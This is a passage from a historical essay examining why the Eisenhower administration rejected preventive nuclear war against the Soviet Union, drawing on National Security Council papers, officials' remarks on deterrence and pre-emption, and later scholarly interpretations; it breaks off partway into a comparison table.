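This reasoning is a strong argument against the plans for threats and pressure that officers had produced since 1953. Measures mild enough to avoid war would not stop the Soviet Union from building bombs, and measures strong enough to stop it would amount to war. The reasoning is not an argument against preventive war, however, because someone who accepted every step could conclude that war was the only policy that would solve the problem. Dulles rejected that conclusion in one sentence, "of course we have ruled out preventive war", and the record contains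 no reasons for ruling it out. Humphrey, the treasury secretary, said that preventive war was "obviously out", and so was an aggressive attempt to roll back communism, because the country would lose its allies and the gains were not worth the risks.

The allies therefore mattered most as a reason against pressure, but they were also a reason against an actual strike. A ruthless planner might have argued that a surprise attack needed the allies' airfields for only a day or two and did not need their approval. But asking for the airfields would have risked the secret, and using them without asking would have exposed the host countries to retaliation for a decision they had no part in. The planner might also have argued that a country with no rival left could manage without an alliance. But Western Europe was part of what the United States was trying to protect, and a war could have wrecked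 it. Dulles called the North Atlantic Treaty area "by all odds the greatest single U.S. asset".

Dulles thought that protecting Americans better than Europeans could be enough to break the alliance. When a panel of experts proposed a large programme of fallout shelters for Americans in November 1957, he told the Council that the United States would lose every ally it had in Europe if it built shelters that the Europeans could not match. By that reasoning, a war that the Europeans had not agreed to would have broken the alliance much faster.

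### Would the Soviet bloc weaken if left alone?

Kennan's Solarium team had assumed that time could favour the West, and in late 1954 Dulles and Wilson both argued that it would. If they were right, starting a war would mean taking an enormous risk to remove a danger that was going to shrink anyway.

In November Wilson asked for patience, to put off another world war long enough for the "seeds of decay" in communism to have their effect. In December he said that communism would ultimately destroy itself, though the United States could do little from outside to destroy it. Wilson had run General Motors, and he drew on his experience with the labour unions to argue that Americans could no more bully the Soviet Union than they could bully the unions. He did not say when or how communism would collapse.

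Dulles expected nationalism to grow in Eastern Europe and expected China to become more independent of Moscow, and he saw slight evidence that this had begun. Power in the bloc might then be spread so widely that no single person could commit all of it to a sudden attack, which would reduce the danger even if nobody in Moscow became friendlier.

Dulles argued for patience on the grounds that a looser Soviet bloc would greatly reduce the threat. This fits badly with his argument against the Chiefs a few minutes earlier, that splitting the bloc would leave the "terrible problem" of Soviet atomic weapons unsolved. A Chinese government that had quarrelled with Moscow would have had no say over bombers on Soviet airfields. Dulles could have replied that Soviet leaders would be more careful about going to war if they were unsure of their allies. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than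 the one he made.

Eisenhower had made another version of this argument to Rhee in July. He said that when the Allies entered Nazi Germany at the end of the last war, they found it on the verge of collapse, and that nobody could know what was going on "in the recesses of the Kremlin". The example is weak support for his argument, because Nazi Germany was collapsing as a result of a world war. He was more persuasive when he reminded Rhee that Rhee himself had spent decades working for Korean independence from Japan without being able to foresee the events that would bring it about.

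At the November meeting, Radford replied that the United States had "only a limited period of time" to reach an accommodation with the communists. Once the Soviet Union had enough atomic weapons, he said, Americans could no longer count on fear to deter it from starting a general war, and the Joint Chiefs could no longer guarantee an American victory. He warned that if the country went on merely reacting, it could expect a showdown by 1959 or 1960. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, agreed that the Soviet Union would be relatively stronger in five years, and nobody at the meeting claimed that communism would have decayed by then.

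The argument from time therefore depended on keeping the peace from the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union would have its arsenal, until the unknown date when the Soviet Union would change. Deterrence was supposed to do that. Dulles also relied on his reading of Soviet leaders, whom he described in December as rather cautious, not reckless like Hitler. He thought they preferred subversion because open aggression would spoil their propaganda about peace.

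Eisenhower answered Radford differently, saying that if American policy was as futile as Radford claimed, the Soviet Union would have no need to go to war, since it would get what it wanted anyway. He repeated the point when Cutler summed up Radford's prediction that the United States would be isolated by 1960 and wide open to attack. This is a good debating reply, because a country that is getting what it wants without fighting has little reason to gamble on an atomic war. But it doesn't show that American policy was working, and someone who feared losing slowly could still have wanted to fight.

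In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs used the Soviet Union's early postwar gains to argue that things would get worse once American superiority was gone. Dulles had a better answer by November 1957. He told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime, and had made no appreciable gains since, although it now had a large nuclear force. The communist victory in northern Vietnam is an awkward exception, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records no comment from him on it. Dulles drew the more natural lesson from the early gains, which was that if superiority had not stopped Soviet expansion, losing it was less of a disaster than the Chiefs supposed, and there was less to gain by fighting to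 keep it.

Rhee raised the hardest question about waiting, which was what it would mean for people living under communism. He told Eisenhower that people in North Korea were crying for help and that their children had been sent to Manchuria. Hundreds of millions of people would live under communism while the West waited for it to decay. Dulles told Rhee that the other side would crack if the West kept up its pressure. Eisenhower said he would listen to any fair plan that had a chance of success and did not involve war, and he was even willing to consider subverting communist countries. Neither Dulles nor Eisenhower denied that waiting would have victims, but they thought an atomic war would have many more, including many of the people Rhee wanted to save.

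Waiting also required Americans to keep up the effort for a long time. On 4 November 1957 Eisenhower told the panel that had studied the shelters that someone had advised him to call for a spurt of activity and not to talk about a problem that would last forty years. He thought this would mislead people, and said Americans had to bring themselves "to carry the load until the Soviets change internally". But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he also said at the meeting that they would carry a challenging load for a couple of years and that it was very hard to get them to accept an indefinite one. He had been worrying about this since 1953. According to an essay published by History News Network, he wanted the Cold War to continue without end because the only other outcome he could imagine was a real war. By 1957 his case for waiting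 required confidence that the United States could keep going, but little optimism about the Soviet Union.

### Could a democracy start a war by surprise?

On 23 January 1956, Eisenhower wrote in his diary about a briefing he had received that month on what an atomic war would do to the United States (Eisenhower, 1956, *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*). As historians quote the entry, he could think of only one way to reduce the losses: if the country had a month's warning of an attack, it could launch a surprise attack of its own during that month. He then gave two reasons why it would not. A surprise attack was against American traditions, and it would need Congress to meet in strict secrecy, vote for a declaration of war and stay in session until the attack had begun, which seemed to him impossible.

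Eisenhower was writing about pre-emption, or something close to it, since in his example the Soviet Union was already preparing to attack. If tradition and the Constitution were obstacles even then, they were greater obstacles to a war against an enemy who was not preparing to attack. NSC 68, which Nitze's group wrote in 1950, had been less strict and allowed an attack to forestall an imminent Soviet one.

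The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and this legal objection to a preventive war was also a military one. If Eisenhower had asked Congress in secret, the plan would probably have leaked, because Congress had 531 members in 1956. If he had asked openly, the debate would have warned the Soviet Union, and a first strike without surprise would have left many Soviet bombers in the air.

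A president who wanted to strike could have tried to get around this barrier by giving the order first and going to Congress the next morning, arguing that a commander in chief may act against a mortal danger. Congress would have found it very difficult to call off a nuclear war that had already begun. Truman had sent American forces to fight in Korea without a declaration of war, but he was responding to an invasion and had a United Nations resolution behind him. Eisenhower would have had neither. The United Nations Charter, which the Senate approved in 1945, forbids one state to attack another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Charter seems to have played little part in the National Security Council's discussions of preventive war.

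The law could not physically have stopped the bombers, so the legal objection mattered only if the president wanted to obey the law. Eisenhower evidently did, since he raised the objection in his own diary, where he had no one to impress.

He had made the point about tradition to Rhee in broader terms. "The free nations have never gone to war deliberately—they cannot," he said. He also said that surprise was important in war, but that free nations could not use it as dictators could. The first claim is doubtful as history, because the United States chose to fight Mexico in 1846 and Spain in 1898. He could more safely have said that a democracy has trouble starting a war in secret. Many voters also remembered Pearl Harbor, which had led Americans to see surprise attack as something an enemy does. Even a successful surprise attack might have changed the country in a way Eisenhower did not want,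 if Americans had learned to accept one from their own government.

### What did the moral objection consist of?

Ridgway had objected on principle in May 1954. The best-known moral statement by a civilian is a remark historians attribute to Dulles in November 1957, that no man should claim the right to decide on an action that would kill tens of millions of people. The remark is not in the State Department record of the Council meeting on 7 November, or in the official summary of a private briefing in Eisenhower's office straight afterwards, which ends with the meeting adjourning "without further discussion". It is best treated as second-hand until someone can tie it to a particular conversation.

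That briefing would have been a natural occasion for it. Sprague told Eisenhower, Dulles and a few others how few of Strategic Air Command's bombers could have taken off within the warning time they were likely to get. Bombers that can't survive an attack are useful mainly to a country that attacks first, so his listeners might have started to consider attacking first. Sprague instead asked for urgent measures to make the bombers less vulnerable.

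As reported, Dulles's remark is about authority. Even if an advocate showed him that a strike would lower the expected number of deaths, he could still answer that no official was entitled to make that choice for the people who would die. His objection, like Ridgway's, therefore did not depend on a calculation of expected losses.

The same officials were prepared to kill on that scale in other circumstances. According to History News Network, Eisenhower told the Council early in his presidency that the United States would have no choice but to go to war if the Soviet Union tried to overrun Europe. In November 1957 he called "maximum massive retaliation" the crux of American defence. Dulles told the Council that week that the United States must preserve, "at all costs", its ability to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union. If no man has the right to decide on the deaths of tens of millions,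 it is hard to see how anyone could have the right to make a sincere threat to kill them.

The usual answer is that whoever starts a war is responsible for it in a way that whoever responds is not, and that the threat of retaliation was meant to ensure that nobody died. Most people accept some version of this, but it limits the moral objection to starting the killing, which left the United States free to prepare for killing on the same scale.

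Later evidence points to a practical objection rather than a moral one. In June 1958, Dulles met defence officials and the Joint Chiefs to discuss whether the allies would still trust the United States to defend them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. *Note From Cutler to Goodpaster* (Cutler, 1958) records that Dulles did not consider preventive war a solution to this problem. In brackets, Cutler added a reason he credited to Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, which was that even with a preventive war, the United States "cannot be safe from terrible harm". These are rough notes, and Dulles may have had other reasons that Cutler did not write down.

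### Would morality have stopped a cheap strike?

The United States never had an attack available that was both safe and decisive, so morality was never the only obstacle to attacking. Its decision not to attack is therefore little evidence of what its leaders would have done if they had had such an option.

Dulles dismissed the idea with "of course" and Humphrey with "obviously", and neither offered a calculation or asked for one. The main official studies of the period generally assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. Governments usually want to know the likely consequences of an option they consider open. That this one showed so little interest suggests that officials had ruled out preventive war before anyone estimated its consequences. Morality is a plausible reason. Another is a shared belief that the military answer was too obvious to need a study, although the officers who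 kept proposing action did not find it obvious.

When people asked Eisenhower why he rejected preventive war, he mostly gave practical reasons. In August 1954 he gave reporters a practical reason and left his moral ones unexplained. He may have been adapting to his audience. Telling generals that their plan was wicked would invite a quarrel, but they would have to take seriously the question of what they would do with Russia afterwards. His moral objections could have led him to look for reasons against the idea in the first place, and the practical reasons could have been the ones that persuaded other people.

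Yet in the September 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower's sense of duty to future generations was his reason to consider starting a war. On 21 December 1954, at the meeting where Dulles and Humphrey treated the matter as closed, Humphrey proposed to stop defending South Asia. Eisenhower objected that if the West lost India, it would also lose the Middle East, and that Humphrey's proposal would create a situation that "would necessitate resort to preventive war". He was using preventive war as an example of something terrible, which fits everything else he said about it, but he also spoke as though the country might one day have to wage one.

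The moral objection would probably have held even if a strike in 1955 had killed no Americans, because so many other people would have died and the need for it would have been so uncertain. By the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's estimate, the strike would still have killed about 60 million people in the Soviet bloc. Dulles's principle applies to them as much as to Americans, and Eisenhower's question about what to do with the ruins would have remained.

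The case against preventive war would have been much harder to sustain if a few accurate weapons could have destroyed the Soviet atomic force and killed only thousands of people. Dulles's remark about tens of millions would not have applied. The allies would have had less to fear, and there would have been a functioning Russia to deal with afterwards. The objection to starting a war at all and the need for a vote in Congress would have remained. Ridgway would presumably still have said no. Eisenhower would probably have refused as long as he thought deterrence was working and the country could afford it. If he had come to believe that war was certain, it is much less clear from his own words that he would have held back.

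## What policy took the place of preventive war?

The Eisenhower administration set out its alternative to preventive war in a series of papers called "Basic National Security Policy", which took precedence over every other NSC paper. Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and other agencies drafted them on the NSC's Planning Board, and Condit writes that the Council normally revised them every year. The administration rejected preventive war in the version from the end of 1954 and again in a version from 1959. It relied instead on deterrence that the country could afford for decades, along with allies, covert action and offers of arms control. But it did not forbid striking first on warning that a Soviet attack was about to begin.

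### The wording from 1953 to 1959

NSC 162/2, the first of these papers to come out of Eisenhower's own policy review, neither proposed preventive war nor ruled it out. The National Security Council (1953) adopted it on 29 October 1953, less than two months after Eisenhower had asked Dulles whether the United States might have a duty to start a war. During the drafting, Eisenhower had said he would prefer to drop the State Department's flat ban on attacking Soviet bloc territory. The Council mentioned preventive war only as something the allies feared. Many Europeans, it wrote, thought American attitudes unstable, "holding risks ranging from preventive war and 'liberation' to withdrawal into isolation".

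The Planning Board rejected preventive war in paragraph 25 of NSC 5440, a draft that the National Security Council (1954) discussed on 21 December 1954. The board wrote that the United States and its allies had no foreseeable prospect of stopping the growth of Soviet nuclear power "except by mutually acceptable agreements with the Soviets or by large-scale military action". Starting such military action for that purpose was "not an acceptable course either to the U.S. or its major allies". In the Council's discussion, Dulles and Humphrey treated the question as settled.

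The Board conceded the main factual claim made by advocates of preventive war. It thought Soviet leaders were very unlikely to accept effective arms control, which left war as the only other way to stop their arsenal from growing. It rejected war without giving reasons. It therefore concluded that if the United States could not remove the Soviet weapons, it would have to influence how Soviet leaders behaved.

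The Board wrote in paragraph 35 that the country and its allies had to reject "the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". The second phrase ruled out provoking the Soviet Union into starting a war, an option the Advance Study Group's May proposal had left open.

The State Department wanted to add an explanation for restraint, which the draft prints in brackets because the other agencies had not agreed to it. State argued that by acting provocatively, the government might lose the domestic support it would need if it ever had to fight. It also warned that if communist rulers concluded that the United States was "bent on aggressive war", they might feel they had "no choice but to initiate war themselves at their own time". State therefore wanted the government to make clear, in what it said and did, that it did not intend to provoke a war.

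State's second reason would apply even to a government without moral scruples, because a rival that expects an attack may strike first. No other agency endorsed the passage, although all of them had accepted something close to it elsewhere in the draft. The Board's agreed estimate was that fear of general war probably would not stop the communist powers from responding militarily to "Western actions considered to be an imminent threat to their security". The other agencies may have thought this estimate was enough without State's passage. The Joint Chiefs also had an obvious reason to dislike a written rule against provocative acts, because they wanted to put more pressure on Moscow.

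The final paper, NSC 5501, followed on 7 January 1955. Condit reports that under it preventive war was an unacceptable way to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power. His summary does not mention State's warning, so the drafters may already have cut it. They had certainly cut it by 1959, when the National Security Council produced its *Basic National Security Policy* in the NSC 5906 series. In that paper, State's last sentence, about making American intentions clear "by word and conduct", directly follows the rejection of preventive war. The sentence still begins with "Hence", although the reasons it referred to are gone.

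The Joint Chiefs were unhappy with NSC 5501. They thought the main objective should be to create, "prior to the achievement of mutual atomic plenty", conditions in which the West could face the Soviet threat with resolution and negotiate to reduce it. They wanted to restore, almost word for word, a sentence from the 1953 paper, NSC 162/2, that had set a deadline of sorts. The final text of NSC 5501 added to the December draft a call to develop programmes "as a matter of urgency" for the years before Soviet nuclear power had greatly increased. It did not include the "positive, dynamic, and timely action" that the Chiefs had in mind.

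A better test of the policy came in February 1956, when the good years that Killian's panel had forecast were about to begin. In a memorandum on the next revision, the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy (NSC 5602)* (1956), the Planning Board wrote that by about the middle of the year the United States would be able to "mount a decisive strike against the USSR", and that it would remain markedly superior until some time in 1958. The Board nevertheless considered the strategy of NSC 5501 still valid. It recommended further work on poor countries, local wars, technology and disarmament, but suggested nothing that would make use of the decisive strike. Even a decisive strike would not have been safe, since the damage estimates of that year were already appalling. But the memorandum gives no sign that anyone on the Board thought the new capability reopened the question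 of preventive war.

In 1959 the Council described "a time of relative nuclear parity" and also rejected preventive war against China. Rejecting war with the Soviet Union was easy by then, because the United States could no longer have fought one without catastrophic losses, so the wording of 1954 and the inaction of 1956 are better evidence of restraint.

### Deterrence without a deadline

In his September 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower wrote that war might become a duty only if the cost of deterrence became unbearable. The National Security Council tried to keep that cost bearable in NSC 162/2, which defined the basic problem as meeting the Soviet threat without "seriously weakening the U.S. economy or undermining our fundamental values and institutions". The federal deficit had reached $9.4 billion in fiscal year 1953, and the Council wanted the necessary military strength "at the lowest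 feasible cost".

The resulting defence policy became known as the New Look. The United States would put its main emphasis on "the capability of inflicting massive retaliatory damage", which cost less than matching the Soviet bloc soldier for soldier. If fighting broke out, it would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The threat to answer aggression with a huge nuclear attack became known as massive retaliation. By December 1954 Eisenhower had decided to cut the armed forces to 2,940,000 people by June 1955 and to 2,815,000 by June 1956.

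The policy also set no "fixed date for D-Day readiness", as the Council noted when it adopted NSC 162/2. D-Day meant the first day of a war. In a public letter to Wilson in January 1955, which Condit quotes, Eisenhower wrote that there was "no single critical danger date" around which the country could sensibly plan its defences. Every argument for preventive war relied on such a date. A country that builds up its forces for one dangerous year also has a reason to use them before they decline, and steady spending avoids that temptation.

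Much of the saving came from cuts to the Army. Just before he retired in June 1955, Ridgway wrote to Wilson that American forces were "inadequate in strength and improperly proportioned" for the country's commitments. He thought the government was failing to carry out NSC 5501, which had also called for mobile forces to deal with local aggression. He pointed out that the communists had gained ground through subversion and local wars despite American superiority in long-range bombers.

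Deterrence also required bombers that could survive an attack. The Council wrote in NSC 162/2 that its conclusions were valid only as long as a surprise attack could not neutralise American retaliation. The Planning Board explained the reasoning more fully a year later. It ranked six Soviet objectives by importance, from the security of the regime down to the spread of communism throughout the world. A general war would put the first objective at risk if even a limited part of the American force survived to strike back. Soviet leaders would therefore almost certainly not start one, even when they could cripple the United States, unless they believed they could destroy or neutralise the American force first.

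On this reasoning, the United States had only to keep Soviet leaders unsure whether its bombers would survive an attack, not guarantee that they would. Atomic plenty also became less frightening, because additional Soviet bombs would make an attack attractive only if they could stop the retaliation. The Board expected "mutual deterrence", in which each side would be strongly inhibited from starting a general war. It warned that this could fail if one side miscalculated, or if a technical breakthrough persuaded Soviet leaders that they could escape effective retaliation.

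Sleeper's researchers at the Air War College had started from the same view of Moscow's priorities but concluded that the United States, while it was ahead, could coerce the Soviet Union. Their plan required Soviet leaders to give up policies and territory under threat, while the Board's conclusion required only that they refrain from an attack that might destroy them.

The bombers also depended on bases in allied countries. The Council wrote in 1953 that host governments would accept the danger of hosting them only if convinced that this was the best way to protect themselves. An ally that suspected the United States of planning to start a war would have had good reason to refuse. Rejecting preventive war was therefore part of what the United States had to offer in return for the bases its deterrent depended on.

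### Covert action and arms control

Deterrence would at best keep things as they were, but the administration also wanted to weaken Soviet power. In NSC 162/2 the Council called for political, economic and covert measures to "create and exploit troublesome problems for the USSR", damage its relations with China, complicate its control of Eastern Europe and slow the growth of its military and economic strength. The Council did not think the United States could detach any major Eastern European country from the Soviet bloc without Soviet consent or war, and it disclaimed any wish to dictate the Soviet Union's internal organisation.

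In practice, much of the covert effort went into countries outside the Soviet bloc, where the risk of war with the Soviet Union was lower. As part of this policy, the CIA helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in August 1953 and Guatemala in June 1954, because US officials feared that communists would gain control of both countries.

Arms control mattered more to the policy's reasoning than to its results. Paragraph 25 implied that it was the only acceptable way to stop the Soviet arsenal from growing. Eisenhower made a modest start with his Atoms for Peace proposal to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Equal contributions would have taken a larger share of the smaller Soviet stock. The plan could also start without foreign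 inspectors inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow had always resisted, because each country would hand over material rather than have its stock counted at home.

The Atoms for Peace proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it did not noticeably slow the production of weapons. Propaganda was part of its purpose. In NSC 5440 the Planning Board cited it as the kind of initiative that would "put the Soviets on the defensive" and appeal to people in communist countries as well as Western ones. Eisenhower may also have wanted a real agreement, since he had first suggested the idea within days of his gloomy memorandum to Dulles.

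His officials disagreed about whether to look for anything more ambitious. In the same draft, the State Department proposed seeking a plan to limit arms, with adequate safeguards. The Joint Chiefs wrote that continuing normal negotiations with Moscow would mostly be "not only fruitless, but perhaps even hazardous".

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Neither side would have had to give up any weapons. The aim was to make it hard for either side to prepare a surprise attack unnoticed, and so to reduce the fear that made striking first seem sensible.

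Soviet leaders rejected Open Skies as a form of espionage, and they had a better reason than American officials usually admitted. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had found that poor intelligence was one of the main obstacles to destroying Soviet atomic forces on the ground. Photographs of every Soviet airfield would have reassured Americans about a surprise attack, but they would also have given Strategic Air Command the target locations it lacked. The Soviet Union, the weaker side, would have given up its secrecy in exchange for an American promise not to exploit the photographs. In July 1956 the United States began taking such photographs anyway, from U-2 aircraft, without Soviet permission.

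By 1959 the Council wanted arms control talks to continue "with particular urgency", and it had made inspection against surprise attack a major objective. It wrote that an inspection system inside the Soviet Union would be significant for American security even without any reduction in weapons. No agreement limiting the size of the Soviet arsenal came into force while Eisenhower was president, so having rejected preventive war, he was left with deterrence.

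### Doubts about massive retaliation

The weakest part of the policy was the threat to start a nuclear war over a limited attack on an ally. The Council noticed the problem in 1953, when it wrote in NSC 162/2 that as general war became more devastating for both sides, the threat of it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression".

Dulles had done more than anyone to promote massive retaliation. But in 1958, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told the military chiefs and Neil McElroy, Wilson's successor as secretary of defense, that the doctrine had worked for eight years but its deterrent strength would now deteriorate rapidly, because the consequences of carrying it out had become so appalling. He thought he could keep the NATO allies in line for another year or two, but not much longer. He believed no president would order the bombing of the Soviet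 Union in response to a Soviet attack in Europe unless the attack was clear-cut and all-out. He asked whether small nuclear weapons might make it possible to defend allies locally.

General Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that moving away from massive retaliation might itself lose the alliance. Quarles, the deputy secretary, made the stronger objection that small nuclear weapons would solve the problem if the United States alone had them, but the Soviet Union had them too, and many more soldiers. He expected any review to endorse the existing doctrine.

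Dulles worried about ambiguous attacks on places such as Turkey, Iran or Germany. He told the meeting that he was not suggesting giving up the ability to retaliate massively, and General Maxwell Taylor, Ridgway's successor and a critic of the doctrine, agreed that the United States could certainly deter a big war. Supporters of preventive war had mainly feared a crippling attack on the United States itself, and deterrence was most believable against that kind of attack. It was weak in smaller conflicts, but a preventive war would have been far out of proportion to those.

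### Striking first on warning

NSC 68 had ruled out preventive war in 1950 but allowed the United States to attack first if a Soviet attack was imminent. Eisenhower's basic policy papers did not repeat this permission or clearly withdraw it. Paragraph 25 of NSC 5440 excluded military action to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power, which is a different purpose from stopping bombers that are about to take off. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs also proposed a phrase, which the Council was using by 1959, about being prepared to fight a general war "should one be forced upon the United States". Under that wording, an officer could easily argue that the Soviet Union had forced a war on the country before any Soviet bomb exploded.

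Eisenhower saw the military appeal of striking on warning, but he dismissed the idea in his diary in January 1956. He was more open to using atomic weapons to protect American troops in Europe. On 8 December 1954, Dulles and Radford told him that the United States had to be free to use atomic weapons on its own decision if its forces there were threatened. According to a White House summary (1954), Eisenhower replied that if those forces were to stay in Europe, "we must and will retain the freedom" to use the weapons. He agreed that the British and French should be told this privately.

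A threat is less than an attack, so taken literally this covered pre-emption. But most of the conversation was about a full-scale Soviet attack that had already begun. Eisenhower thought NATO's supreme commander would need some discretion to judge whether attacks were so dangerous that he had to respond before the allied governments finished consulting each other. That would have let a general decide how to respond to an attack, and perhaps start using nuclear weapons, but not begin the war.

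Similar worries about time led Eisenhower to give some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In March 1956 the National Security Council (1956) issued NSC 5602/1, under which nuclear weapons would be used "as authorized by the President". After considering a Joint Chiefs memorandum on the subject, Eisenhower approved an extra sentence that left him to decide what authorisation to give in advance. By 1959, under the revised policy, designated commanders were to be ready to use nuclear weapons "when required in defense of the command".

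Historians have since found that in 1956 Eisenhower let air defence commanders use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, with detailed instructions to come later, for emergencies in which an attack left no time to get a decision from the president. The main reason was to protect deterrence. Soviet planners would have had a reason to destroy the national government if they had expected that to prevent retaliation. The drawback was that an officer, possibly with poor information and damaged communications, might have to decide whether an attack had really started.

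### Robert Sprague and General LeMay

General Curtis LeMay, who commanded Strategic Air Command from 1948 to 1957, was reportedly prepared to pre-empt a Soviet attack. In September 1957, Sprague was helping to lead the panel that recommended fallout shelters, and he was investigating how few American bombers could take off before Soviet bombs arrived. By Sprague's later account, which historians have often repeated, this did not trouble LeMay. He told Sprague that American aircraft were flying secret missions over Soviet territory and would detect preparations for an attack. If he saw the Russians massing their bombers, he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his policy.

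The story depends on one man's memory of a private conversation, recalled long afterwards. LeMay may also have been boasting, or trying to get rid of a civilian who had found an embarrassing weakness in his command. Still, what he reportedly said fits his military problem, since his bombers were so vulnerable on the ground. The United States had not yet fitted its bombs with electronic locks, so the main safeguard against an unauthorised strike was the officers' discipline.

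LeMay was describing pre-emption, since he proposed to strike only once the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Sprague was right that the basic policy papers gave no commander authority to start a war on such evidence.

### How far did this blur pre-emption and prevention?

The distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attack depends on how reliable and how early the warning is. An American attack is plainly pre-emptive if Soviet crews are loading bombs and starting their engines. But the Soviets might gather bombers at northern bases to prepare an attack, to hold an exercise, or to protect the planes after seeing American forces go on alert. In his diary entry, Eisenhower supposed a month's warning. Soviet leaders could still change their minds during that month, so an American strike at the start of it would be much like a preventive war.

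The State Department's deleted warning points to the further danger that the two countries could have fought a nuclear war neither wanted, each convinced it was defending itself. Soviet leaders who believed the United States might attack would have had reason to ready their own bombers. American reconnaissance would have detected the preparations, and someone who thought like LeMay would have treated them as the signal to strike.

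Anderson had tried to stretch the definition of self-defence to cover preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, an essay written after the Bush administration revived the subject, goes further and questions the distinction between pre-emption and preventive war. It treats the distinction as largely "a strong moral preference for peace over war", and suggests that pre-emption may refer to cases where war was inevitable and preventive war to an immediate choice of war over peace.

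But whether war is about to happen anyway is a question of fact, and it matters a great deal to the decision. In the calculation of expected losses, q, the chance that war comes later, is close to one for a government that has good evidence of an imminent attack, and the war it is trying to avoid is the worst kind, one that begins with an enemy first strike. For a government considering preventive war, q is a guess about what other people will decide several years later. Evidence of an imminent attack can be wrong, but analysts can check it against more photographs and intercepted messages, whereas in 1954 they had no way to check what Soviet leaders would want in 1960.

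The two policies also lead to different behaviour. A government that is willing only to pre-empt will not attack a rival that arms itself but does not prepare to strike, so it must let the rival catch up. Between 1954 and 1959 the Soviet Union went from a few hundred atomic weapons to what the NSC called relative parity, and Eisenhower took no military action to stop it. He had a tempting occasion to attack in the autumn of 1956, when American superiority was at its greatest. Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, and Moscow threatened Britain and France over their invasion of Egypt. American forces increased their readiness, but neither superpower attacked the other.

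The option of striking on warning did not become a disguised policy of preventive war, but it did create a risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. That risk was greatest while the bombers were easy to destroy on the ground, because the United States might lose its ability to retaliate while it checked a warning. The remedy was a retaliatory force that could survive a surprise attack, which the National Security Council had called for since 1953. Strategic Air Command began keeping some of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and in November 1960 the first submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol, hidden underwater where a first strike was very unlikely to hit it.

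## How do scholars explain the refusal, and did later events justify it?

Scholars working from many of the same documents disagree about why the United States never fought a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Some stress how strong the temptation was, and many think expected military losses held leaders back. Others credit Eisenhower's long-term strategy, his horror of nuclear war, or a moral rule that most Americans accepted. These explanations all fit the 1950s fairly well, so they are better tested against two cases outside his presidency, Truman's restraint while the Soviet Union had no bomb and American restraint towards China's nuclear programme in the 1960s.

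### The rival explanations

The historian Marc Trachtenberg did most to start the modern debate, with a 1988–89 article on how American leaders responded to the shifting nuclear balance. He found that preventive thinking was widespread in the early 1950s and that top government officials took it seriously. He returned to the subject in a 2007 essay on preventive war in American foreign policy. In a discussion of a later collection of his essays (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), Betts pointed out that Trachtenberg had started with the opposite view and that his own research had changed his mind.

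The reviewers also had objections. Robert Jervis questioned Trachtenberg's habit of treating separate actions as one coherent policy, because leaders often improvise and contradict themselves. Eisenhower's private remarks on war, for example, look like a plan only if they are read together. Jost Dülffer thought that striking first had remained a secondary option, even against the Soviet Union, and Betts thought Trachtenberg understated the difference between pre-emption and preventive war.

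Two other works from the same years widened the evidence beyond the president. Tami Davis Biddle reconstructed Project Control in a 1989 article, and *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) traced the question of preventive war from 1945 to 1955. This history is hard to reconcile with the claim, in History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War*, that Americans dismissed Cold War advocates of preventive war as "a crowd of loonies". Admiral Radford, who wanted to take Project Control to the White House, was chairman of the Joint Chiefs. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that people forget such episodes because they do not want "to sully democracies with planning for the initiation of wars".

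To explain why the government resisted the temptation of preventive war, Robert Bowie and Richard Immerman emphasised Eisenhower's strategy in their 1998 book *Waging Peace*. They argued that he used Project Solarium and the National Security Council to settle on a policy the country could sustain for decades, and that this policy ruled out preventive war. Bowie had run the State Department's Policy Planning Staff at the time, so he knew the process first-hand but also had some reason to think well of it.

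Campbell Craig gave a darker explanation in *Destroying the Village*, also from 1998. He argued that Eisenhower came to believe any war with the Soviet Union would become thermonuclear, and set out to avoid all such wars. Eisenhower even resisted plans for limited war, so that in a crisis his advisers would have to choose between compromise and total destruction.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone gave the strongest version of the moral explanation in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007). He argued that Americans of the 1940s and 1950s shared an "anti-preventive war norm", a belief that attacking without an imminent threat was illegitimate, and that this belief had a decisive effect on policy. He acknowledged that prominent scholars disagreed, holding that leaders had rejected preventive war purely because of the military difficulties. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic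 Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), which also argues against current American nuclear policy, presents a version of that view. It concludes that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has thought dominance achievable or safe.

International relations theorists focus on the shift in power. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that a leading state is most likely to start a major war when it expects a deep, irreversible decline. The United States was losing its nuclear advantage in the 1950s, but it had a much larger economy than the Soviet Union and could expect to stay strong.

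Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observed that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. If rivals can see such a decision, their threat of preventive war should deter it, and nobody has to fight. But a state may hope to finish arming before its rivals notice, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
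|---|---|
| Strong temptation | Leaders consider force whenever a rival is about to gain a dangerous weapon |
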